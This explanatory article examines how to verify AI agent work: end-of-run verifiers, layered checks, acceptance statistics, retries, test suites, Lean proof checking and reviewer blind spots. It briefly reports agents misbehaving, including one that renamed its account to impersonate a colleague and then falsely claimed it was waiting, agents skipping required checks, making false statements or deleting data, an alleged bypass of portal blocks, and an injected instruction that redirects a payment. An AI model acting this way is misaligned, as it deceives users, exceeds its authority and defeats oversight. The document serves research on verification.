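# Final verifiers and layered checks: what it takes to trust the output of an AI agent

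## Agent runs, verifiers and what "trustworthy" asks for

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It searches the web, opens files, runs code, sends messages or moves money, and after each result it decides what to do next. A task may take five such steps or several hundred. The person who delegated it rarely follows them all, and usually receives a finished product with some sign that it passed a check, such as software tests that ran without errors, approval from a second language model, or a colleague's review. How much that sign is worth depends on what the checker could examine and on what the person meant by trusting the output.

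*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) introduced the pattern that most agents still follow, a repeated cycle of thought, action and observation. A thought is text in which the model plans or assesses its progress, and it changes nothing in the outside world. An action is a call to a tool, and an observation is whatever the tool returns. One cycle is a *step*, and the full sequence of steps on one task is a *run* (or trajectory).

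In the plain version of this loop, a single model picks the strategy, chooses and formats each action, and judges whether the result is good enough. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) points out that no component outside the loop can reject the output. An *end-of-run verifier* adds such a component. It is any check, by a program, model or person, that accepts or rejects the work once, after the agent has finished.

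### A constructed example: three suppliers and an invoice

Take a small manufacturer that buys cardboard boxes. The owner gives an agent a folder of documents on three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. She asks it to read them, compile a table of prices, pay Alder's open invoice of €4,800, and write a one-page report that recommends a supplier for next year. The case is invented. Something can go wrong at each stage of it:

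| Stage | An error that could enter | Would the finished report show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent opens Cedar's price list from last year, although the current one is in the same folder. | No. Old prices look like any other prices. |
| Table | Birch quotes per bundle of twelve boxes, and the agent enters the figure as the price of one box. | Perhaps. Birch comes out about twelve times as dear as its rivals, and an attentive reader may wonder why. |
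| Payment | An outsider has planted a sentence in one of the documents with a "new" bank account for Alder, and the agent pays into it. | No. The line "Alder invoice, €4,800, paid" reads the same whichever account received the money. |
| Report | The agent recommends Cedar as the cheapest, although its own table has Alder lower. | Yes, provided the table is attached. |

The owner could find the mistake about Cedar by going back to the folder. She could find the one about the payment by comparing her bank statement with an earlier invoice from Alder, though by then the money would already have left her account. Reading the report more carefully wouldn't help in either case.

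### What a check can look at, who does it, and when

A checker can examine the finished artifact (here the report), the final state of the environment (the bank account, the files, a database), or the path (the record of the run). *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, illustrates the difference between artifact and state with a flight booking. The agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

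An agent can also reach the correct final state by a path that breaks the rules. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated customer-support desk whose rules require an eligibility check before any refund. If an agent skips the check and refunds the correct full price to a customer who was in fact eligible, the reply and the amount refunded are the same as in a proper run.

A recorded run may lack the evidence about the final state that a verdict needs, as *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes, and the verifier must then judge what the agent chose to record. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which only some requirements about how the agent should work leave traces in the final state. For the others, a judge without the recorded run may rely on the agent's own account, which lets the agent claim work it never did.

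Four kinds of verifier are common in practice. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows the rules, but it does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. A *test suite* runs a piece of software and compares its behaviour with what the test writers expected. Such checks are inexpensive and repeatable, but, as Afoud and Wu put it, they pass any work that is wrong in a way their rule does not express. A *reviewer model* is a language model that judges an agent's output or actions. It can handle free text and open-ended tasks, but its verdicts can vary between attempts, and Anthropic advises teams to calibrate them against human experts. A *person* with the right expertise is the usual standard for judging the other kinds, but human review is slow and expensive.

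A proof checker can't verify the cardboard box task, but other checks are possible. A few lines of code could compare the account number on the transfer with the one on file, a reviewer model could judge whether the recommendation follows from the table, and the owner may know that Alder has not changed banks. Each check can accept bad work or reject good work, and how much to trust an acceptance depends on the rates of both errors.

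Checks can also happen before the end of a run. Before the agent starts, someone can read the brief and settle whether "pay the open invoice" covers any account or only the one on file. A filter can screen what the agent reads. An *action gate* decides whether a proposed action, such as the transfer to Alder, may run. A *step check* examines a plan, a fact or an intermediate result during the run. In the example, it might test whether all the prices in the table are for the same number of boxes. *Layered checks* are several checks at different points of a run, each able to stop or correct it.

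A school problem used in *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) shows why early checks help. Ducks lay 16 eggs and their owner eats three. The sub-agent responsible for the subtraction returns 5 instead of 13, and the later sub-agents fail because they need that number to work out the day's earnings. Checking the final answer would reveal the failure but not its cause, which a check on the first subtraction would find.

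Some systems use both. In *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, one reviewer model receives only a single intermediate entry and the entries it depends on. Another receives the whole record and works back from the answer to the problem statement.

### Three things a user may mean by "trustworthy"

When the owner calls the agent's work trustworthy, she may mean that the result is correct: the prices are right, Alder has been paid, and the recommendation follows from the evidence. She may mean that nothing harmful happened along the way, for instance that the agent did not forward Birch's confidential quote to Cedar while asking for a better offer. Or she may mean that the agent worked only for her and did not follow instructions a stranger had put in a document.

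In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction under the names reliability, safety and integrity. Their definitions help explain why one check may not cover all three. They describe a task by a condition G on the outcome, a set I of invariants that must hold, a set A of authorized actions, and a budget B. The agent has completed the task if G holds in the final state. It has completed the task in compliance with policy only if every action was also in A and the invariants held where they applied.

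G is a condition on one moment, so a checker with full access to the final state can in principle decide whether it holds. The condition on actions covers the whole run, so the checker can decide it from the final state only if every forbidden action leaves a trace there. A forwarded quote, for example, may leave no trace anywhere the owner thinks to look.

It is even harder to tell whose instructions the agent followed. If Alder really had changed banks and the owner had confirmed the new account herself, the agent would also have made a transfer to a new account and written the same line in its report. Only the source of the account number would differ from the fraud. To tell the two cases apart, a checker needs *provenance*, the record of where a fact or instruction in the run originated. Engineers call planted text like that used in the fraud *injected instructions*, or prompt injection.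 A model may obey such text as if its user had written it.

In practice, a run can have some of these properties without the others. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", asked a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An end-of-run verifier would easily reject this run, since there is no repository and no server. It would not find the renamed account unless it also checked the user directory, and rejecting the run would not change the name back.

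The runs that pass are more worrying. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs by three models on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark that mainly scores the end result. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as a breach of policy or a false statement to the customer. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because a language model judged the runs, and when the researchers read 131 of the cases themselves, they also found faults in the benchmark. Some of the violations they counted, such as ignoring a customer's stated preference, may also do no harm.

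*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) measured completion and trust on the same runs. An agent called Fo finished 71% of its errands, and in 94% of the runs that contained a trap, it did nothing the user had not agreed to. On the errands and traps the two agents had in common, a rival called OpenClaw scored 42% for completion and 74% for trust. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that more secure models also tended to be more useful, with a correlation of 0.94. This helps someone choose a model, but it is much less help in deciding whether to accept a particular run, because a model with a good record on both measures can still do damage while completing a task.

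A verifier can be designed to check more than one of these questions. The reviewer model in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) may pass a run only if the evidence supports both that the agent completed the user's request correctly and that it took no unauthorized action because of instructions embedded in what it read. AgentDojo, a benchmark for injected instructions, has separate checks for the user's task and the attacker's goal. The wording of such checks matters. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that under AgentDojo's strict criterion, an attack succeeds only if the agent reaches the attacker's exact goal, so a transfer that the attacker prompted but that went to the wrong account counts as a failed attack, even though the user still lost her money.

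Without a record of the agent's steps, even the basic facts can stay in dispute. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the Australian government's statement that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a health statistics site in June 2026. The prime minister said the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the site's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have had to get around any blocks. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" but did not specify those actions. At the time of Martin's report, neither side had released the agent's activity logs, and inspecting the agent's final output could not settle what it had done to produce it.

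### Is the end the right place to check?

One view is that only the end result matters, so that is what to check. A customer who wants a working program does not care in what order the agent opened the files. Anthropic's engineers similarly conclude that, when testing agents, it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. They found that checks for a fixed sequence of tool calls were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test designers did not foresee. They also caution that end checks can misjudge a good result. On one flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and "failed" the test as written, though they considered its solution better for the user.

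Experimental evidence supports late checking. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding verification to seven coding models. In the most successful group of designs, a separate model, starting afresh, inspected the work just before acceptance, ran its own checks and sent its findings back for repair. These designs raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they raised it by 3.9 to 6.6 points at almost no extra cost. Reminders during the run helped less, with average gains of 3.5 to 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench and −0.3 to 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

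However, the reminders were only instructions for the agent to check its own work, so the experiment does not compare an independent reviewer at the end with one along the way. Both benchmarks also score only correctness, meaning whether the agent solved the task, and they run in disposable test environments where a harmful step has no real consequences.

The opposing view is that a last reviewer inherits the *blind spots* of the process it reviews, meaning the kinds of error it systematically misses because it lacks the evidence or shares the mistaken belief. Afoud and Wu argue this about reviewers that run on the same model as the agent and read the same tool outputs. They write that such reviewers are least reliable exactly where the agent is least reliable. If one of them compares the owner's report with the price table, it will find that the two agree on Cedar's old prices, since the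 report took them from the table. Afoud and Wu's pilot, 47 runs with a small model, could not test the claim, because no run ended in a confident wrong answer for a reviewer to miss. For now the claim rests on reasoning about the set-up, and reviewers of other designs may do better.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) makes the related argument that the process that produces a defect sometimes cannot detect it, as when a spreadsheet formula evaluates differently from how it was written. The system can find such defects only by reading the output again by an independent route. This is a reason not to rely on reviewers who depend on the agent's account, but the check can still happen at the end of the run, since anyone can reopen a spreadsheet after the agent has finished.

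So the answer varies between tasks and even within one task, depending on whether the reviewer has access to evidence that the agent did not supply and whether a mistake can safely go unnoticed until the end. The recommendation in the owner's report meets both conditions, because the folder is still there and she has not yet signed a contract. The €4,800 transfer meets only the first. The bank statement and Alder's earlier invoices provide independent evidence, but a reviewer who checks them at the end does so after the transfer has gone through.

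## What one final acceptance is worth, and when it is enough

Suppose a reviewer model approves the owner's supplier report. The chance that the report is correct depends on how often the reviewer makes mistakes and, just as much, on how often the agent gets such reports right before review.

### What an acceptance adds

Let p be the share of the agent's work that is correct. The verifier has a false alarm rate a, the share of correct work that it rejects, and a miss rate m, the share of wrong work that it accepts. Of all the work, a fraction p(1 − a) is correct and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)m is wrong and passes. The probability that accepted work is correct is therefore

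p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)m]

Doctors use the same calculation, Bayes' theorem, to interpret a positive test for a disease. If a verifier with a = 5% and m = 20% checks 1,000 pieces of work and 700 are correct, it accepts 665 of those and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so about 92% of the accepted work is correct. If only 300 are correct, the same verifier accepts 285 of those and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so only about 67% of the accepted work is correct.

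The table gives the probability that accepted work is correct for other values, with a fixed at 5%.

| Share correct before the check | m = 20% | m = 5% | m = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 92% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 67% | 89% | 98% |
| 10% | 35% | 68% | 91% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by (1 − a)/m, which is 4.75 for the verifier above. Misses matter far more than false alarms to someone deciding whether to trust an approval. Eliminating this verifier's false alarms would raise the factor only to 5, while halving its misses would double it to 9.5.

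False alarms also do harm, because they throw away good work. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied the effect of having a reviewer model screen an agent's patches on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per bug, screening lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again.

A team has to estimate a and m from runs whose outcome it already knows. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set a verifier's threshold so that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen limit with a stated level of confidence, and notes that the same method can limit misses instead. By the paper's rule for the smallest usable sample, a 5% limit on misses at 95% confidence requires at least 59 runs known to have failed, and a 1% limit requires 299. The guarantee holds only for new runs that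 resemble the ones in the sample.

That last condition matters when a team upgrades its agent. Iyengar measured how often the standard tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, accepted wrong programs from 17 different models. The miss rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for the stronger GPT-4o. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests have more trouble catching them. Its accepted work may still be better. Suppose the tests never reject a correct program. If a model is right 10% of the time and the miss rate is 1.5%, 88% of its accepted programs are correct. If a model is right 90% of the time and the miss rate is 31%, 97% are correct. But a team that assumed the old miss rate still applied to the new model would expect 99.8%.

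### Retrying until the verifier accepts

When a verifier rejects an agent's work, the obvious response is to run the agent again. Each attempt ends in a correct acceptance, a false acceptance or a rejection, and only a rejection leads to another attempt. If attempts are independent and the probabilities of these outcomes stay the same, work accepted after several rejections is as likely to be correct as work accepted on the first attempt.

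Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. Write s = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)m for the chance that a single attempt passes. The chance of ending up with correct work after at most N attempts is

[p(1 − a)/s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The first factor is the probability from the previous section, and the second approaches 1 as N grows. Suppose the agent succeeds on a task 30% of the time and the verifier has a = 5% and m = 20%. One attempt then yields accepted, correct work with a probability of 28.5%. Three attempts raise this to 54% and ten to 67%, after which further attempts add almost nothing. This is below the 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct, because the process often stops at a wrong attempt that the verifier accepted. The chance of delivering wrong work also rises, from 14% with one attempt to 33% with ten.

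Tasks the agent can't do at all are worse, because every acceptance of them is false. With a miss rate of 20%, ten attempts at an impossible task produce a false acceptance 89% of the time. Suppose the agent always gets 700 of 1,000 tasks right and the other 300 wrong. After one attempt each, 92% of the accepted work is correct, as before. If the agent may try each task up to ten times, the verifier accepts practically all of the 700 correct results and about 268 wrong ones, so the correct share falls to 72%. With unlimited attempts it would fall to 70%, the share of tasks the agent could do in the first place, and the verifier's approval would carry no information.

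*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this effect in programming. Many researchers at the time hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its program passed the tests. The paper used the ordinary tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and much larger test sets for the same tasks to measure correctness. False acceptances became more frequent as the number of attempts grew, because models solved the easy tasks early and the later attempts went to the hard ones. Some weak models could not reach GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

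They also weighed the harm done by wrong programs against the benefit of right ones. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, accepted work is worth having only when more than 80% of it is correct. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even if the attempts cost nothing. When the relative harm was high enough, the best number was zero. However, false acceptances grew at quite different rates across model families, for reasons they could not explain.

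Iyengar's later work measures how much tasks vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. One practical lesson is to stop at the first acceptance, since further attempts can't raise the chance of being right. In simulations on programming-contest problems, this rule used 5% to 25% less computation with about the same success.

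All of this assumes that the agent starts afresh each time. If it learns why the verifier rejected its work, it can do better on the next attempt, which is how the late inspections that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested raised accuracy. But the agent can also learn from the explanation what would satisfy the verifier, which isn't always the same as doing the task.

### Selecting and training against the same verifier

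A verifier that gives scores can also choose among several attempts by picking the one it scores highest. An attempt may score highly because it is good or because it contains a flaw that the verifier overlooks. Iyengar shows that with many candidates, the success rate depends much more on how reliable the verifier's very highest scores are than on its average reliability.

Using a verifier to choose among several answers has had mixed results. Iyengar examined Weaver, a score that combines many judges and scoring models. Picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% correct answers on a set of maths problems, against about 81% for selection based on single judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it gave only about 43%, worse than a single call to one judge. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had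 more success with a small verifier they trained on runs with human-labelled mistakes. Letting it choose among an agent's runs raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%, though the gains on software bugs and biological data analysis were only about two to three points.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a test that a team can run before it relies on such a choice. The team gives the verifier pairs of explanations whose true quality is known and counts how often it scores the worse one higher. A verifier that checked only the outcome did so in 50.4% of pairs, no better than a coin toss, because faithful and unfaithful explanations contained the same correct decision. Another verifier, which did not penalize padding, erred in 20.8% of pairs and scored explanations that cited everything above ones that cited only what mattered. Anyone who used it to pick the best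 of a hundred explanations would probably end up with a padded one.

Training pushes in the same direction for longer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models for mathematics and coding, a model gets a reward whenever its response passes an automatic check. The reward for a wrong response that passes is just as large as for a right one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this makes a model worse. Suppose the check accepts 60% of responses at first and a tenth of those are wrong, so that 54% of all responses are correct. After training, it accepts 80%, but now four tenths of those are wrong. The reward has gone up, and the share of correct responses has fallen to 48%. (These numbers are invented, but Moya and his co-authors observed the same pattern when they trained a language model.)

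They also proved that the problem can't be detected from the training record alone. The record contains the prompts, the responses and the verifier's verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted response were correct. To tell the difference, someone has to check a sample of accepted responses by other means. In their experiment, corrections based on such audits reversed the decline.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short, simple programming tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with a separate set of about a hundred per task. After 400 training steps, the two versions of the main model differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks. The weaker tests did reward wrong programs, but the share of such rewards did not grow during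 training, and the untrained models already produced the same errors. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, but the result means that a leaky verifier doesn't always corrupt what a model learns. Even so, a miss rate measured on ordinary work may not apply to work that the same verifier has selected or rewarded.

### The case for checking only at the end

The best argument for a single final check comes from *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a 1984 paper by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark. It uses the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk, the memory, the copying software or the network may damage the data on the way. Engineers could add a safeguard at each point, but even a perfect network wouldn't guarantee that the right bytes ended up on the second disk. To check that, the receiving computer has to read the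 finished copy and compute its checksum, a short number derived from the contents, which the program compares with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the program copies the file again.

Once this final comparison is in place, the safeguards along the way are not needed for correctness. They only save effort, because a long file sent over a bad connection might otherwise need many attempts. Without the final comparison, the safeguards can give false confidence. Saltzer and his co-authors describe a network at MIT that checked data on every link. One computer between links sometimes swapped bytes while moving data within its own memory, where the link checks could not detect the error. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to find the errors by comparing their files with old printouts.

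A checksum has a miss rate close to zero. A 32-bit one misses a random corruption about once in four billion cases, so an accepted copy is nearly certain to be right even if most copies fail, and retrying is safe for the same reason.

The argument depends on conditions that file copying meets and many agent tasks don't. The first is that the output can be compared exactly with an original. Parts of the owner's task meet this condition, since the account number can be checked against the one on file and prices against the current price lists. But a recommendation has no original to compare it with, so a reviewer model can only estimate whether it is sound. A later section covers the error rates of these estimates.

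Retrying a file copy also costs almost nothing. It takes seconds, and the second attempt has a fresh chance of success. Another agent run may cost as much as the first and fail for the same reason. Of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar counted 26 that none of 175 submitted systems had fixed. An exact check would prevent the user from accepting a wrong fix for one of these bugs, but the user would still pay for many failed attempts.

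Finally, a failed copy does no harm, because it sits on the receiving disk until the next attempt replaces it. An agent can do damage that a new attempt won't repair. One agent that Rahman and colleagues studied ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment, in a run that the benchmark scored as solved. An agent's failed attempt is harmless if the agent works in a disposable copy of the environment and nobody uses the result before the check.

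### Proof checkers

Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting all three conditions. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and Lean's core program, the kernel, checks each step against the axioms and earlier results. A failed proof harms nobody, and another attempt takes only computing time.

In August 2026, Lean's acceptance of a proof allowed people to trust a very large piece of work by agents. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents took about eleven days to produce a complete formal proof that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, of which people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. It uses Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no gaps, and two independent programs outside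 Lean also checked it. People can know that the theorem follows without reading the 13 million lines or trusting the agents that wrote them.

As Saltzer, Reed and Clark would have predicted, the agents' checks on each other's work saved effort, but the correctness of the final theorem did not depend on them. On the last day, one agent approved a false intermediate statement. Before anyone had tried to write a proof, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. If no agent had caught the error, Lean would still have rejected any proof of the false statement.

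The run also had its own version of the MIT problem. The agents' platform checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it depended on were true, so a circular argument could have passed every check. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, one of the agents warned the team that this was not yet the full test. They still had to rebuild the whole proof from its source and confirm that each proof matched its statement, that no extra axioms had been added, and that the theorems did not depend on each other in a circle.

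Two months later, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Some hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by its staff wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. In this case the final check was stricter than decades of expert reading. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a flaw in a published argument for one of the intermediate theorems, which they got around by another route.

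The formal statement may still differ from what people meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that an agent never spends more than its limit, and writes the condition as "limit − spent ≥ 0". In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If both amounts are natural numbers, the condition is true however much the agent spends. Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't show that the agent stays within its limit.

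The risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem because its statement fits on one line. Anthropic also used a comparison program to confirm that this line matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. The classification of finite simple groups takes more care because its statement refers to several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in any of their definitions would change the theorem. For most of what people ask of agents, such as a sound recommendation or a useful program, nobody has a formal statement.

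Even a proof that appears to pass Lean's check can be bogus. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, presents an example a few lines long. It exploited a bug in an operation that cuts up text, which returned an empty string by Lean's definition but the full string in the compiled program. Anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. Anyone could have spotted the trick by asking Lean to list the axioms behind the proof, because the list contained an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler.

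Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives similar advice. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. The post argues that such code is strong evidence, but that readers should first run some tests on it if an AI wrote it. In many cases, according to the post, nobody had yet done so systematically. It also mentions an earlier bug that did affect the soundness of Lean itself. That is a good reason to use a second, independent checker, as Anthropic did. These precautions take little work compared with reading the proof.

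### Test suites

A proof covers every case its statement describes, while a test suite covers only the inputs someone thought to include. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the positive numbers in a list. One model's version also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Such gaps are common in the test suites that researchers use to train and compare agents. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan (2026) of two coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, in which 25–28.5% of the examined tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These figures don't measure how often agents actually produce such solutions, so they aren't miss rates. Stricter tests are imperfect too. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests during training but failed the larger set, and found that only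 about 48% were actually wrong.

In a study by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, four active maintainers of three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would add each patch to the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Since such decisions vary, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so METR expressed all results relative to that figure.

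After this adjustment, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged into the project. Some were written in poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the bug. The study shows that passing the tests was a very different standard from being good enough to use. It does not show that half of the accepted patches were wrong, because only broken code and unfixed bugs count as errors in the acceptance formula.

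Agents may do better today than they did in the study. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, and the agents had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR stresses that better instructions might solve many of the problems. The evidence from maintainers is still limited to a few projects, because an earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and used METR's own staff as reviewers.

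Test suites also reject good work. METR had maintainers review a small sample of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found one bug for which the tests had rejected a valid fix. According to OpenAI, this happens because the tests in such benchmarks often come from the original developers, who wrote them to confirm one particular change, so a different but equally good solution may fail.

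How far a passing test suite can be trusted therefore depends on where its expected results come from. If an agent rewrites a program in another language and its behaviour should stay exactly the same, the old program can supply the right output for any number of inputs. Comparing the two programs' outputs is then almost as good as a checksum for the behaviour the tests cover, and one check at the end may be enough, as long as the agent works on a copy. If the agent is building something new, the expected results come from someone's idea of what the program should do, and the tests can miss whatever that person left out.

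## What a reviewer of the finished output cannot see

A reviewer model can judge work even when nobody has worked out the expected results in advance. But it can draw only on the report, any other material it receives, and what it learned in training, and some errors don't show up in any of these.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of AI assistants' answers in which people have marked the errors. Someone asked what people typically pay to add a storey to their home. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. The researchers gave a reviewer model only this reply and asked three times whether it contained an error. The reviewer found none each time, since the reply reads like a careful refusal to guess. When they added the passages, the same reviewer found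 an error, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

### Why a better reviewer may not help

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, explains the difficulty. Let W stand for everything the work should agree with, such as the passages, the price lists or the bank details. Let Y be the finished report and V the reviewer's verdict. If the reviewer sees only Y, then

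I(W; V) ≤ I(W; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, no amount of thinking about a report can bring back information about the sources that the report has lost.

In the cardboard box example, the report's line about the payment reads the same with and without the fraud, so a reviewer that sees only this line must be equally likely to accept it in both cases. For errors of this kind, 1 − a equals m, and an approval doesn't change the odds that the work is correct. Using a stronger model or repeating the reading ten times wouldn't change this. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) similarly reports that monitors, models that screen agents' records for unsafe behaviour, did no better than chance when the deciding fact was missing from the record, however long the record was.

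A reviewer's own knowledge can make up for some of the missing evidence. General knowledge of what cardboard boxes cost may be enough for a model to notice that Birch's price is twelve times too high, but it won't supply Alder's account number or what Cedar charges this year. Even a thorough knowledge of building costs would not have exposed the error about the house extension, because the assistant's claim was about what three particular passages contained.

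Seeing the question can also mislead a reviewer. On one set of questions and answers, a reviewer wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answers, and 54% when it also saw the questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the reviewer to form its own answer and treat any difference as an error, although the wording of the two prompts also differed.

### Changing only what the reviewer sees

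Their experiments cover seven public datasets, including news summaries, translations, answers to questions and responses to detailed instructions. The main comparisons kept the model, its instructions and the scoring the same and changed only the material shown to the reviewer. One measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items the reviewer flags and the share of good items it leaves alone. In the notation of the acceptance formula this is 1 − (a + m)/2, and a coin toss scores 0.5. Another measure is F1, which combines *recall*, the share of real errors the reviewer catches, with the share of its complaints that are justified.

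On two of the datasets, they compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the three models.

| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on 1,100 claims about documents | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| F1 on RAGTruth answers | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| Share of the text of an error-free answer that the reviewer flags | 73–80% | 25–57% |

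Opus, the strongest of the three models, reached an F1 of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier model with the source reached 0.336. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest model, but the three models' balanced accuracies without the source were within 0.022 of each other. The researchers note that three models are a narrow range. A model with much wider knowledge might do better on claims about public facts, but it would still lack the information in the owner's folder.

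The last row of the table shows that a missing source causes false alarms as well as misses. On news summaries, a reviewer without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, though it also caught slightly fewer errors. An owner who gets objections to four out of five correct sentences will soon ignore the objections.

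Checking a text for internal contradictions does not replace checking it against the source. When Kumar and colleagues added a detector for such contradictions to a reviewer that lacked the source, the reviewer's recall on RAGTruth fell from 65% to 30%. False alarms also fell. However, most of the errors marked in RAGTruth contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer.

The figures based on a reviewer's free-text complaints are less certain, because they depend on the rule for matching each complaint to an error that people marked. With a lenient rule, access to the source raised recall on RAGTruth from 65% to 91%, but with a strict rule it made no clear difference. The table avoids this problem because its figures come from the datasets' own labels and scoring rules.

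The researchers also wrote down 83 testable predictions before doing the relevant runs. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction but only 32 met the threshold they had set, and most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed. For example, they expected measures of how much information a question and its source carry to predict where a reviewer without the source does badly, but these measures were almost useless. So there is good evidence that withholding the source does harm, but no reliable way yet to calculate how much harm a particular missing document will cause.

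### Which material, and how much of it

A reviewer doesn't need to read the whole source. In a test on 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the reviewer only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The reviewer kept 98% of the recall it had with the full text. Unjustified complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer, which missed the target they had set in advance. When they instead removed only those sentences, unjustified complaints nearly tripled. The best inexpensive improvement was to number the source sentences and require a citation for each complaint, which lowered unjustified complaints to 2.88 per correct answer with almost no loss of recall.

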